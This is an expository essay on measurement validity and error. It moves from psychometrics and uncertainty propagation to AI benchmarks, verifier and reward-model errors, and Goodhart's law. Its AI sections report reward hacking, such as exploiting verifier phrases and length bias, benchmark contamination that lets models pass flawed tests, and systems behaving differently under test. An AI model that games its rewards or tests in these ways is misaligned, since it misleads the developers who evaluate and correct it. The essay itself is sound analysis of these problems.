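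The causal definition of validity doesn't include a way to detect it. To find out whether reading ability causes the marks, the school would still need the kind of evidence that goes into a nomological network, or an experiment in which it teaches half the pupils to read better and checks whether their marks rise. Taken literally, the definition is also very permissive. Poor eyesight lowers marks on a reading test, so the test would count as a valid measure of eyesight too. We therefore also need to know how much each cause contributes, which returns us to Cronbach and Meehl's percentages.

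### Is ability a quantity?

Reading scores, like patients' ratings of pain, might show order but not amounts. Michell (2000), in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, charged that psychologists had assumed some mental attributes are quantities, had never seriously tested the assumption and had hidden this omission behind an unusual definition of measurement. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, adds that the mathematician Otto Hölder clearly stated what makes an attribute a quantity in 1901, three years before the paper on general intelligence that can be taken as the start of *psychometrics*, the science of mental tests. The field's usual curriculum still leaves Hölder out.

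Nobody can lay two abilities end to end like two rods, so Michell wants psychologists to use an indirect test called *additive conjoint measurement*, which looks at how two attributes combine. Suppose Ann does as well on medium questions as Ben does on easy ones, and Ben does as well on hard questions as Cal does on medium ones. If performance depends on ability minus difficulty, Ann must do as well on hard questions as Cal does on easy ones. If she does much better, no set of numbers for the three pupils and the three levels of difficulty will fit that rule.

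Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, accept that the criticism bears on the classical model, score = t + e, but think it largely misses *item response theory*. Models of this kind give the probability that a particular person will answer a particular question correctly. In the simplest one it is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

where a is the person's ability, d is the question's difficulty and e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.72. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and someone one unit better has a 73% chance. Borsboom and Mellenbergh argue that these models don't let anyone test on its own the hypothesis that ability is a quantity, because it comes bundled with the rest of the model. Michell replied, in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, that the charge was against psychometricians rather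 than models, and that what an experiment tests depends on what the experimenter already accepts.

Both sides could be right, since a model can contain a testable assumption that its users neglect to test. The dispute matters more for some uses of a score than for others. The school can rank its pupils either way, but if reading ability is only ordinal, it can't take a ten-point rise among weak readers and a five-point rise among strong ones as evidence that a new teaching method helped the weak readers more.

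### Choosing the right correlations

To validate a measure by its correlations, researchers need some idea of what the correlations should be. In *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) call construct validation sound in principle and liken it to how people improved thermometers. But they object that well-being researchers rely on statistics and avoid asking what well-being is.

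People taking the Satisfaction with Life Scale respond to five statements about their lives. The scale's developers found that a single underlying dimension accounted for 66% of the variance in the answers. Among 53 elderly people in Illinois, the scores correlated 0.43 with ratings from a long interview. That correlation is adequate by the field's standards, but it means the scores and ratings shared only about 18% of their variance.

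Almost any pattern of correlations can seem plausible for well-being. In a large international survey, people's evaluations of their lives tracked material prosperity more closely, while their reports of feelings tracked things like having friends to count on and being respected. Some researchers concluded that life evaluations are the better measure because they correlate more strongly with income and good government. But if well-being consists of feeling good, it may not depend much on income. Alexandrova and Haybron point out that no statistical test can settle this.

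Alexandrova and Haybron find another sign of the problem in a popular mood questionnaire, the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule. Its makers began with a long list of English mood words and used statistics to drop those that made little difference to the results. The remaining twenty include "attentive" and "alert" but not joy, sadness or peace of mind. Alexandrova and Haybron propose that every validation study should also discuss *normative validity*, which is how well a measure reflects what is important about its construct. This would count against a measure that no theory of well-being supports. It would be less useful for choosing between life evaluations and feelings, because serious theories support both.

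Some concepts may be too loose to measure on any one scale, as the philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt have argued about the social sciences. For example, one family has a low income but owns its home, while another earns more but spends so much on debts that it can't heat its flat. Giving each family a single poverty score would require deciding how much weight to give income and warmth, and the meaning of "poverty" doesn't determine those weights. A statistician can define poverty as an income below some threshold, or publish several scores. Either is reasonable, as long as nobody treats the income figure as a measure of everything people mean by poverty.

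### Benchmarks for AI systems

Developers compare AI systems by their scores on *benchmarks*, sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Many benchmarks are named after a construct, such as reasoning or safety. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this makes evaluating generative AI a problem of social-science measurement, like measuring democracy or ideology. They recommend first defining the broad concept explicitly, then building an instrument from that definition, and only then taking measurements.

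Many developers skip the definition. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks for stereotyping, relied on online workers but gave only a general account of what a stereotype is. The workers had to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one, and they may have decided differently. To the objection that current evaluations "kind of work", Wallach and colleagues reply that this is no longer enough when so many people use the systems. Their reply shows why better measurement matters, but not that their method provides it. A better argument for the method is that people who can't read code can dispute a written definition. For instance, one evaluation's definition of demeaning language had left out calling disabled people "inspirational".

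For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity. For instance, a benchmark that borrows questions from a no-calculator exam will contain numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model that scores well may do worse with larger numbers.

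Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On a test of 200 questions, a score of 80% has a standard uncertainty of about 2.8 percentage points if the questions are a random sample of those the developers could have asked, so a two-point lead could easily be luck. The review's own percentages also have limited reliability. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so small differences between the review's percentages don't mean much.

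Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied Campbell and Fiske's reasoning to benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, and compared how the rest ranked the models. Benchmarks tended to agree more if they measured the same concept, but the scoring format mattered about twice as much. When the team distinguished benchmarks only by whether they used a language model as the judge, sharing a concept no longer predicted agreement. A benchmark's format seems to affect its scores much as the classmates' general impressions affected the ratings in 1934.

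BBQ is a test of social bias, but its accuracy score may measure reasoning ability more than bias. That score is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. A typical question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy rankings of models agreed more closely with rankings from reasoning benchmarks than with those from other bias benchmarks. The difference in average correlation was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23.

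The same study found that reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as benchmarks within either group agreed with each other. The two groups may measure the same thing, but their scores could also rise together because newer and larger models tend to be better at everything, just as shoe size and reading ability both increase as schoolchildren get older. The team acknowledges that it didn't correct for general ability. Weak agreement among safety benchmarks is also ambiguous, because a useful score can combine signs that need not go together, as the Apgar score does with five signs of a newborn's health. The method does pick up real distinctions, as models that scored well for refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on benchmarks that penalise refusing harmless ones.

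### Faulty tests and remembered answers

A benchmark with a sensible definition can still mark right answers as wrong. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software faults from public projects. A model is given a description of each fault and changes the code, and hidden tests score the result. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 after three engineers had checked each problem. It later audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed, with at least six engineers reviewing each (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

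They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

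The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that were hard for the model, so we can't extend it to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. A model that scored much higher would have to be meeting requirements it hadn't been given.

Some models could do that because they had probably seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description did not. When OpenAI probed models from three companies, each could reproduce details of the original fixes for some tasks. This problem, called *contamination*, arises when a benchmark's questions or answers get into a model's training data. The flawed tests make it worse, because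 a model that remembers the original fix can pass them and rank above a model that is better at programming. If every model failed them, they would lower all the scores without changing the ranking.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while teams of five engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Both reviews covered only 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they would have missed any faults in the other tasks.

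If all 249 tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 66%. But some had tests so weak that incomplete solutions could pass, and a model can sometimes guess a requirement the task doesn't state. So the faults push scores both up and down, and nobody can correct a score by adding a fixed number of points.

### When measuring changes the thing measured

Measuring people can also change them, an effect called *reactivity*. Someone who starts a food diary may eat fewer biscuits because they have to write each one down. The diary could then be accurate for that week but misleading about what the person usually eats. AI systems can also behave differently under test than in ordinary use.

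Sometimes only the answers change. People answer a personality questionnaire differently when the instructions are to tell the truth and when they are to look good to an employer, and Cronbach and Meehl took such differences as a limit on what the answers can show about someone's usual behaviour. Coaching for a test can have either effect. If it improves a pupil's work in school as well as the mark, the test has correctly registered a change in the pupil. If it improves only the mark, the test is a poor measure of what the school wanted to know. (What happens when people have a strong reason to raise a number is the subject of Goodhart's law.)

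An experiment can reveal reactivity. Suppose a school worries that asking pupils about anxiety makes them anxious. It could give the questionnaire to a random half of them in September and to all of them in December. If the pupils who answered it in September score clearly higher in December than the others, the first questionnaire probably had an effect. The school would still need other evidence, such as absences or teachers' reports, to tell whether those pupils had become more anxious or only more willing to admit it.

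## How does measurement error pass into a result or an objective?

When a school averages its pupils' reading scores, or uses them to predict exam results, errors in the scores carry over into the result. The calculation reduces some of these errors and amplifies others. If we know how large the errors are and how they are correlated, we can often work out how they will affect the result. The same reasoning applies when the result is a reward that developers train a learning system to increase.

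### From the inputs to the result

A technician measures the mass of a piece of sandstone as 100.0 g (standard uncertainty 0.1 g) and its volume as 50.0 cm³ (standard uncertainty 0.5 cm³). Its density is 100.0/50.0, or 2.00 g/cm³. The uncertainty of the density depends on how much the density changes when each input changes a little. An extra gram would raise it by 1/50, or 0.02 g/cm³, and an extra cubic centimetre would lower it by about 100/50², or 0.04 g/cm³. These rates are the partial derivatives of the result, called its *sensitivity coefficients*.

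JCGM derives a general formula from them. Suppose someone calculates y from two inputs, with sensitivity coefficients c₁ and c₂. Small errors e₁ and e₂ in the inputs then produce

error in y ≈ c₁e₁ + c₂e₂

Squaring both sides gives

(error in y)² ≈ c₁²e₁² + c₂²e₂² + 2c₁c₂e₁e₂

Nobody knows e₁ and e₂, but we can average both sides over the values they might take. If each error averages zero, the average of e₁² is the square of the standard uncertainty u₁. The average of e₁e₂ is the *covariance* u₁₂, which is positive if the two errors tend to go in the same direction, negative if they tend to go in opposite directions, and zero if they are independent. The result is the *law of propagation of uncertainty*:

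u(y)² = c₁²u₁² + c₂²u₂² + 2c₁c₂u₁₂

With more inputs, there is a squared term for each input and a covariance term for each pair.

The technician measured the mass and the volume with different instruments, so we can take the covariance as zero. The mass contributes 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 g/cm³ to the uncertainty, and the volume contributes 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 g/cm³. The density is therefore 2.00 ± 0.02 g/cm³. The volume accounts for 99% of the squared uncertainty, so a perfect balance would barely reduce the total.

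### Errors that go together

The covariance term can matter more than all the others. In an example from JCGM, a laboratory calibrates ten resistors of 1,000 ohms against the same standard resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohms, and connects them in series to make 10,000 ohms. Any error in the standard affects all ten resistors equally, so their uncertainties add up to 10 × 0.1, or 1 ohm. If their errors were independent, the total would be uncertain by only 0.1 × √10, or 0.32 ohms. The covariances therefore account for nine tenths of the squared uncertainty.

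JCGM assumes that comparing each resistor with the standard adds negligible error. Even if each comparison added an independent error as large as the standard's, the total uncertainty would rise only from 1 ohm to 1.05 ohms.

Shared errors can also cancel. In a subtraction, the two sensitivity coefficients have opposite signs, so a positive covariance reduces the uncertainty. Thermometer A reads 0.7 degrees too high on both Monday and Tuesday, but the difference between the two readings has a standard uncertainty of only about 0.1 degrees. A nurse can use a badly calibrated thermometer to tell whether a patient's temperature is rising, as long as she uses the same one each time.

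### Why averaging stalls

An average is a calculation too, in which each of n readings has a sensitivity coefficient of 1/n. Suppose that each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and that all the readings share an offset with a standard uncertainty of 0.5. The squared uncertainty of one reading is 1² + 0.5². Any two readings have a covariance of 0.5², because the offset is the only error they share. Putting these into the propagation formula and simplifying gives

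u² = 0.5² + 1²/n

| Readings | Standard uncertainty of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 |

No number of readings gets the uncertainty below 0.5. After the fourth reading, the offset contributes more than the random error does, and it soon makes sense to spend the effort on something else, such as finding a second instrument with an independent offset of about the same size. Averaging five readings from each instrument would give an uncertainty of 0.47, which is lower than ten thousand readings from one of them would give.

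JCGM's version of this calculation also includes an error of scale, such as the error from a tape that has stretched by 0.1%. This error grows with the quantity measured, from 1 mm over a metre to 10 cm over a hundred metres, and averaging doesn't reduce it either.

### Where the straight-line formula fails

The propagation formula treats the calculation as a straight line near the measured values. This works for the sandstone because the density changes at a nearly constant rate as the volume goes from 49.5 to 50.5 cm³. If the uncertainty were 10 cm³, a volume of 40 cm³ would give a density of 2.50 g/cm³, which is 0.50 above the estimate, while a volume of 60 cm³ would give 1.67 g/cm³, which is only 0.33 below it. A symmetrical "plus or minus" would then be misleading.

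A supplement to the guide, also by JCGM (2008), includes a case where the formula fails completely. An engineer wants to know what fraction of the microwave power reaching a meter bounces back. The fraction is a² + b², where a and b describe the reflected wave, and the engineer measures both as 0 with a standard uncertainty of 0.005. The graphs of a² and b² are flat at zero, so both sensitivity coefficients are zero, and the formula gives a reflected fraction of zero with no uncertainty. But a and b are probably not exactly zero, and a small departure in either direction makes the fraction positive. Its average over the possible values of a and b is 50 millionths, and its standard deviation is also 50 millionths.

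Including the curvature of the graph gives the right standard deviation, but the usual normal curve around zero would still give a 95% interval from −98 to 98 millionths. Half of that interval is impossible because a meter can't reflect a negative amount of power. In such cases, JCGM recommends the *Monte Carlo method*, in which a computer draws a random value for each input from its probability distribution, calculates the result and repeats this many times. A million draws gave an interval from 0 to 150 millionths.

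The failure is easy to miss. If the engineer had measured *a* as 0.05, the formula would have given an uncertainty of 500 millionths, when the correct figure was 502. Someone who tested the software only on values like that would conclude that it worked. Simulation avoids this problem but, like the formula, leaves out any source of error that nobody has thought of.

### Error in a fitted line

Researchers often use measurements to estimate how one thing depends on another. In this invented example, a doctor wants to know how much blood pressure rises for each extra gram of salt eaten per day. The true answer is 2 units. Salt intake varies between people with a variance of 4. The doctor measures intake with food diaries, which add an independent random error with a variance of 1, so the diaries' reliability is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8.

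Least squares, the usual method of fitting a line, gives a slope equal to the covariance of the predictor and the outcome divided by the variance of the predictor. The diary errors are unrelated to blood pressure, so they leave the covariance at 2 × 4 = 8, but they raise the variance of the predictor from 4 to 5. The fitted slope is therefore 8/5 = 1.6, which is 0.8 of the true slope of 2. Statisticians call this *attenuation*. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* explains that its extent depends on the reliability. It happens because very high diary entries tend to overstate how much salt people eat.

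Random errors in the individual diaries have produced a systematic error in the slope. Recruiting a million people would make the estimate of 1.6 very precise but would not correct it. Random error in the blood pressure readings would do less harm, because it would scatter the points around the line without flattening it.

The slope of 1.6 still gives the best predictions of a patient's blood pressure from a diary entry, but it is wrong for estimating how the patient's blood pressure would change if he ate a gram less salt. If the doctor knows that the diaries' reliability is 0.8, she can divide 1.6 by 0.8 to recover the true slope.

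### When the true value varies around the recorded one

Random error in a predictor doesn't always flatten the line. *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* describes a hypothetical series of islands contaminated after a nuclear accident. If researchers don't know how much radiation each person received, they can record the island's average dose for everyone who lives there. The true doses then vary around the recorded one, which is called *Berkson error*. The salt diaries have *classical error*, because the recorded intake varies around the true one. According to *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment*, Berkson error arises when researchers assign one value to a whole group, while classical error comes from an imprecise measuring device.

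Suppose the recorded doses have a variance of 4 and people's true doses vary around them with a variance of 1. These deviations are unrelated to the recorded doses, so the covariance of recorded dose and illness is the true slope times 4. The fitted slope is that covariance divided by the variance of the recorded doses, which is also 4, so it equals the true slope.

Both kinds of error make a real effect harder to detect. *Does Timing Matter?* reports simulations with 50 data points each, in which every fit to data with errors had wider confidence intervals. In one Berkson case the fit was also poor, even though the estimates were reasonable.

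The islands' averages also have to be right. If one faulty instrument made every recorded dose 20% too low, the fitted slope would be 25% too high, and radiation would look more dangerous than it is. When researchers defend a finding by arguing that measurement error would only have weakened it, they are relying on the simple classical case. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* warns that classical error can bias results in any direction when there are several predictors, and that errors related to the outcome can too. For example, people who have had a stroke may remember their old diet as saltier than it was, which would exaggerate the effect of salt.

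When two predictors are correlated, error in measuring one can shift part of its estimated effect to the other. Suppose smoking raises a health risk by 1 unit for each standard deviation of smoking, coffee has no effect, and the two have a correlation of 0.5 because smokers drink more coffee. If the smoking questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and the researchers measure coffee perfectly, the fitted slopes will be 0.75 for smoking and 0.125 for coffee. Part of smoking's effect appears in the coffee slope because coffee drinking contains information about smoking that the questionnaire missed.

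### Marks as rewards

In *reinforcement learning*, an AI system produces answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and programming, the score often comes from a *verifier*, an automatic check that gives 1 to an answer it passes and 0 to one it rejects. In a common method, the system answers each question several times, and training makes the answers that score above the average for that question more likely.

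A verifier can pass wrong answers and reject right ones. If a system gets a share a of its answers right, and the verifier rejects a share m of right answers and passes a share f of wrong ones, then

observed pass rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f = f + (1 − f − m)a

Suppose system A is right 70% of the time and system B 60%.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of right answers | 0.70 | 0.60 |
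| Pass rate with 20% random errors of each kind for both | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Pass rate with 30% false passes for B only | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Random errors at the same rate for both systems shrink the gap from 0.10 to 0.06 but keep the order. The gap is multiplied by 1 − f − m, here 0.6, which statisticians call *Youden's J*. This resembles attenuation and can be corrected in a similar way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend having people mark some of the answers too, estimating f and m from those, and calculating (pass rate − f)/J. For system A, this gives (0.62 − 0.20)/0.6, or 0.70. But dividing by J also enlarges the uncertainty in the pass rate, so a verifier with a J near zero is almost useless even after correction.

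False passes that favour one system can reverse the ranking, as in the last row. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions with known answers, and two other models judged their responses. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judges' raw marks put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. The judges could hardly distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a J of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen.

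Correcting both models' marks with the same error rates made the result worse, putting Gemma 33 and 22 points behind. Using separate rates for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points with one judge, too wide to show which model was ahead. A more stable method, which relied more on answers with known marks from each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 14 points. Fiedler recommends making weaker claims when J is low, rather than looking for the correction that gives the best-looking result.

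### Random and systematic marking errors in training

The factor J also appears in training. Because f raises every answer's expected score equally, comparing each answer's score with the average removes f and leaves the difference between right and wrong answers multiplied by J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model this mathematically in *Rate or Fate?*. When J is positive, right answers become more common, though more slowly than with a perfect verifier. When J is zero, nothing improves, and when it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. In the model, random errors change only how long learning takes, but experiments on trained systems show that they can also reduce final accuracy.

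This depends on the errors being random. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) defines random errors as unrelated to anything about the question or the answer except whether the answer is right. A systematic error depends on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. Suppose a verifier makes random errors 20% of the time, so that right answers score 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2, but passes 90% of the wrong answers that contain a certain phrase. If only one wrong answer in a thousand contains the phrase, the overall rate of false passes rises only from 20% to about 20.07%, and an audit would probably miss the problem. Yet the system would score higher on average with a wrong answer containing the phrase (0.9) than with an ordinary right one (0.8).

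Real verifiers make many systematic errors. In the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected way, such as "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". Four versions of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key. Language models used as verifiers tend to be too lenient, and some approve an answer that consists only of a colon. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% and wrongly passed none, while a language model wrongly rejected 16.2% and wrongly passed 33.6%.

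The error rates can also change after someone has measured them. One verifier that worked without an answer key caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. A developer who checked such a verifier only at the start of training could therefore be relying on outdated error rates. The rates also depend on what the developer means by a right answer. If the aim is sound reasoning, a correct final answer reached by bad reasoning is a false pass, and a verifier that checks only final answers will not detect it.

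### Preferences as rewards

Many tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence, have no answer key. Developers instead ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a *reward model* to predict the choices. As Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the standard approach uses the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

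where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers and e is the mathematical constant. It is the same curve as in item response theory, with two rewards in place of ability and difficulty. If people prefer A 90% of the time, the gap between the rewards is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. Only the gap matters, so adding 5 to every reward would change nothing.

If people press the wrong button at random in 10% of the comparisons, A wins 82% of the recorded comparisons (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and the gap falls to 1.52 (ln(0.82/0.18)). A still has the higher reward, and more comparisons would make its lead clearer.

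However, the slips shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones. A true gap of 5 becomes 2.14, and no fitted gap can exceed 2.20, because even a much worse answer wins 10% of the recorded comparisons. This can matter when training improves answers to some kinds of question but worsens others. Suppose a change improves the answers to two kinds of question by 2.20 each and worsens the answers to a third, equally common kind by 5. The change lowers the total true reward by 0.60 (2.20 + 2.20 − 5 = −0.60), but appears to raise the total by 0.90 (1.52 + 1.52 − 2.14) when rewards are fitted separately to each recorded pair. Random errors can therefore preserve the order of any two answers to the same question and still reverse the order of two systems.

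A consistent habit among the raters is harder to deal with. Suppose they tend to favour longer answers, as if every extra hundred words were worth 0.5. A clear answer of 100 words is better than a padded one of 400 words by 1.0, but the padding adds 1.5 to the longer answer's reward, so the longer answer scores 0.5 higher. The choices used to train the reward model don't by themselves show whether people liked the length or something valuable that came with it. More comparisons from the same raters would only make the estimate of 0.5 more precise. Recruiting more raters helps only if their habits differ.

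Wang and colleagues write that reward models can also learn to favor an authoritative tone and neat formatting in this way. Replacing the human raters with an AI judge is cheaper, but they point out that the reward then fails to account for whatever the judge overlooks. Using a single judge also makes the errors more alike, because the same biases affect every comparison.

### What training adds

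A trained system can also fall short of the objective that its developers wrote down. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) follows a standard approach and divides this shortfall into three parts. In an invented example, a lender trains a model to predict house prices, and the written objective is to make the average error on new houses as small as possible.

| Prediction rule | Average error on new houses (£ thousand) |
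|---|---|
| Best possible rule | 20 |
| Best rule that this kind of model can represent | 23 |
| Rule of this kind that does best on the training data | 29 |
| Rule that training actually produced | 30 |

*Approximation error* is the 3 lost because the model can represent only some rules. *Estimation error* is the 6 lost because the training data are a limited sample. *Optimisation error* is the 1 lost because the training algorithm stopped before it found the best rule for those data. Estimation error can arise when the sample contains a misleading pattern. For example, a model trained on photographs of insects can learn to associate them with leaves and then fail to recognise an insect on a different background.

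Maier and colleagues state that none of the three parts can be negative. That is true of approximation error, but optimisation error can be negative, because stopping training early sometimes produces a rule that does worse on the training data and better on new houses. If the last figure in the table were 28, the optimisation error would be −1. This doesn't affect their main point that the total shortfall is almost never zero in practice.

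The written objective can be wrong as well. Suppose the lender trained the model on asking prices, which are easy to collect, but wants to predict selling prices. More data and longer training can bring the predictions closer to the best possible estimates of asking prices, but they don't reduce the gap between asking and selling prices, just as averaging more measurements doesn't reduce an offset they all share. Maier and colleagues add that this gap can be arbitrarily large even when a system comes close to the best possible score on its written objective.

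When developers use a reward model, errors arise at two stages of training. The reward model has its own approximation, estimation and optimisation errors, on top of any errors in the raters' choices. Developers then train a second system to score well on the reward model, and the same three kinds of error keep that system from scoring as high as possible. Errors at the second stage can offset errors at the first. If the reward model has learned the raters' preference for long answers, a system that has only partly learned to maximise its score may write shorter and better answers than one that maximises it fully.

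## Does choosing by a fallible measure let the error take over?

A school that buys the reading course with the best trial result is using a measure to choose, and so are developers who train a system to score as high as possible on a reward model. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel when someone averages many measurements, but picking the highest score makes overestimated options more likely to be chosen.

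Discussing monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularised a shorter version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which is what most people now mean by *Goodhart's law*. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) points out that it long remained an adage with no mathematical form. The adage doesn't specify how much worse the measure becomes, or under what conditions.

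The *optimiser's curse* is narrower and easier to prove. It is the tendency of the option with the best estimate to turn out worse than estimated. The name comes from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler, according to a statistics blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026). It can occur even when nobody cheats and each estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option will, on average, overestimate its value by 0.85.

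AI researchers call the combination *Goodhart's curse*. Anyone who searches for the highest value of a proxy is also unintentionally searching for the places where it most overstates the true objective. A wider search can reach more of those places, but it does not follow that a hard enough search will find only error.

### The best of a hundred options

Let V be an option's true value and U its measured score, so that

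U = V + error

Suppose V and the error are independent and normally distributed among the options, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top option scores about 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.5.

Value and error have the same distribution here, so on average each contributes half of any score. The top option's expected true value is therefore about 1.8, and its score is too high by the same amount on average. It is still a good choice, because an option picked at random would be worth 0 on average, and even choosing by true value would yield an average of only 2.5.

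| Number of options | Top score | True value of the top scorer | Highest true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

A wider search increases the disappointment, but it also increases the true value of what the search finds.

If the error's variance is 9 instead of 1, the highest score among 100 options averages 7.9, of which 7.1 is error and 0.8 is true value. Error makes up nine tenths of that score, but the option chosen is still better, on average, than one picked at random.

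The disappointment also depends on how close the options are in true value. With two equally good options and errors of standard deviation 1, it averages 0.56. If one option is better by 3, it averages only 0.06, because the errors rarely change which one is chosen. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaces some of the original simulated figures, but the conclusion that disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart still holds.

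### Shrinking the estimates

The disappointment is predictable, so people can subtract it in advance. If true values average m, then in the normal case

expected V = m + r(U − m)

where r is the variance of V divided by the variance of U. This is the reliability of the score, and in the example it is 1/2. Halving the top score of 3.5 gives 1.8, which is what the option is worth on average.

Halving every score keeps the same option in first place, so it corrects the expectation without improving the choice. But if some estimates are noisier than others, *shrinkage* can change the choice too. Suppose the gains from reading courses average 2 points with a variance of 4. Course A showed a gain of 4 points in a large trial with a standard uncertainty of 1, and course B showed a gain of 6 points in a small trial with a standard uncertainty of 3. The reliability is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, for A and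 4/(4 + 9), or 0.31, for B. The shrunken estimates are 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 for A and 2 + 0.31 × 4 = 3.2 for B, so the school should buy A.

How well this remedy works depends on how well the analyst knows the variances. If the analyst halves every score when the error's variance is 4, the best of 100 options will have, on average, a shrunken estimate of 2.8 and a true value of 1.1. Smith and Winkler used a *hierarchical Bayesian* analysis, in which the amount to shrink each estimate is calculated partly from the others. In a simple version, the analyst measures each option several times. If scores vary with a variance of 5 between options and 4 between repeated measurements of one option, the true values have a variance of about 1. But if an error recurs whenever anyone measures the same option, the analyst will mistake it for true value.

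A search will exploit any mistakes in the correction, which is why sceptics object that the remedy only moves the problem. But small mistakes in the variances do limited harm in the normal case. If the error's variance is 1.2 and the analyst assumes 1, the remaining disappointment is about 0.17, a tenth of what it would be without any correction.

### Worley's argument and the mosquitoes

Worley argues that Goodhart's law applies to every attempt to optimise anything. A control system, such as a thermostat, has to act on a measurement of whatever it controls. No measurement is free of error, so the error affects what the system does. Worley claims that under enough optimisation pressure, which can simply mean regulating something for long enough, the error comes to dominate the result. If so, people can only contain the problem by measuring better or optimising less. Worley offers this as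 a rough argument, not a proof.

One critic replied with the example of a government that wants to reduce mosquito numbers and has a noisy count for each county. It will spend too much in some counties and too little in others, but its efforts will still be roughly right, and there will be fewer mosquitoes. Suppose the true counts average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 200, the noise has the same standard deviation, and the government sprays the tenth of counties with the highest counts. With perfect counts, the sprayed counties would average about 1,350 mosquitoes. With the noisy counts, they average about 1,250, which is still about 250 more than counties picked at random.

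The critic worried more that someone under heavy pressure might bribe the surveyors to report low counts. Worley answered that "error" was meant to cover every source of error, including bribery.

That answer protects the conclusion but weakens the argument for it. Every measurement plausibly contains some error, whether from small random errors or from bribes, but it doesn't follow that every measurement contains an error that grows when someone tries harder. Random noise in the traps, for example, doesn't make the surveyors any more corrupt. Another participant added that more accurate traps would reduce the misdirected spraying but not the bribery.

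A measure can contain error without the error taking over the choice. Suppose every option's score is within d of its true value. The top scorer's true value is at least its score minus d. Its score is at least as high as the best option's score, which is at least the best option's true value minus d. The top scorer's true value is therefore within 2d of the best option's, however many options there are. If a thermometer is never wrong by more than half a degree, the room with the lowest reading is at most one degree warmer than the coldest room.

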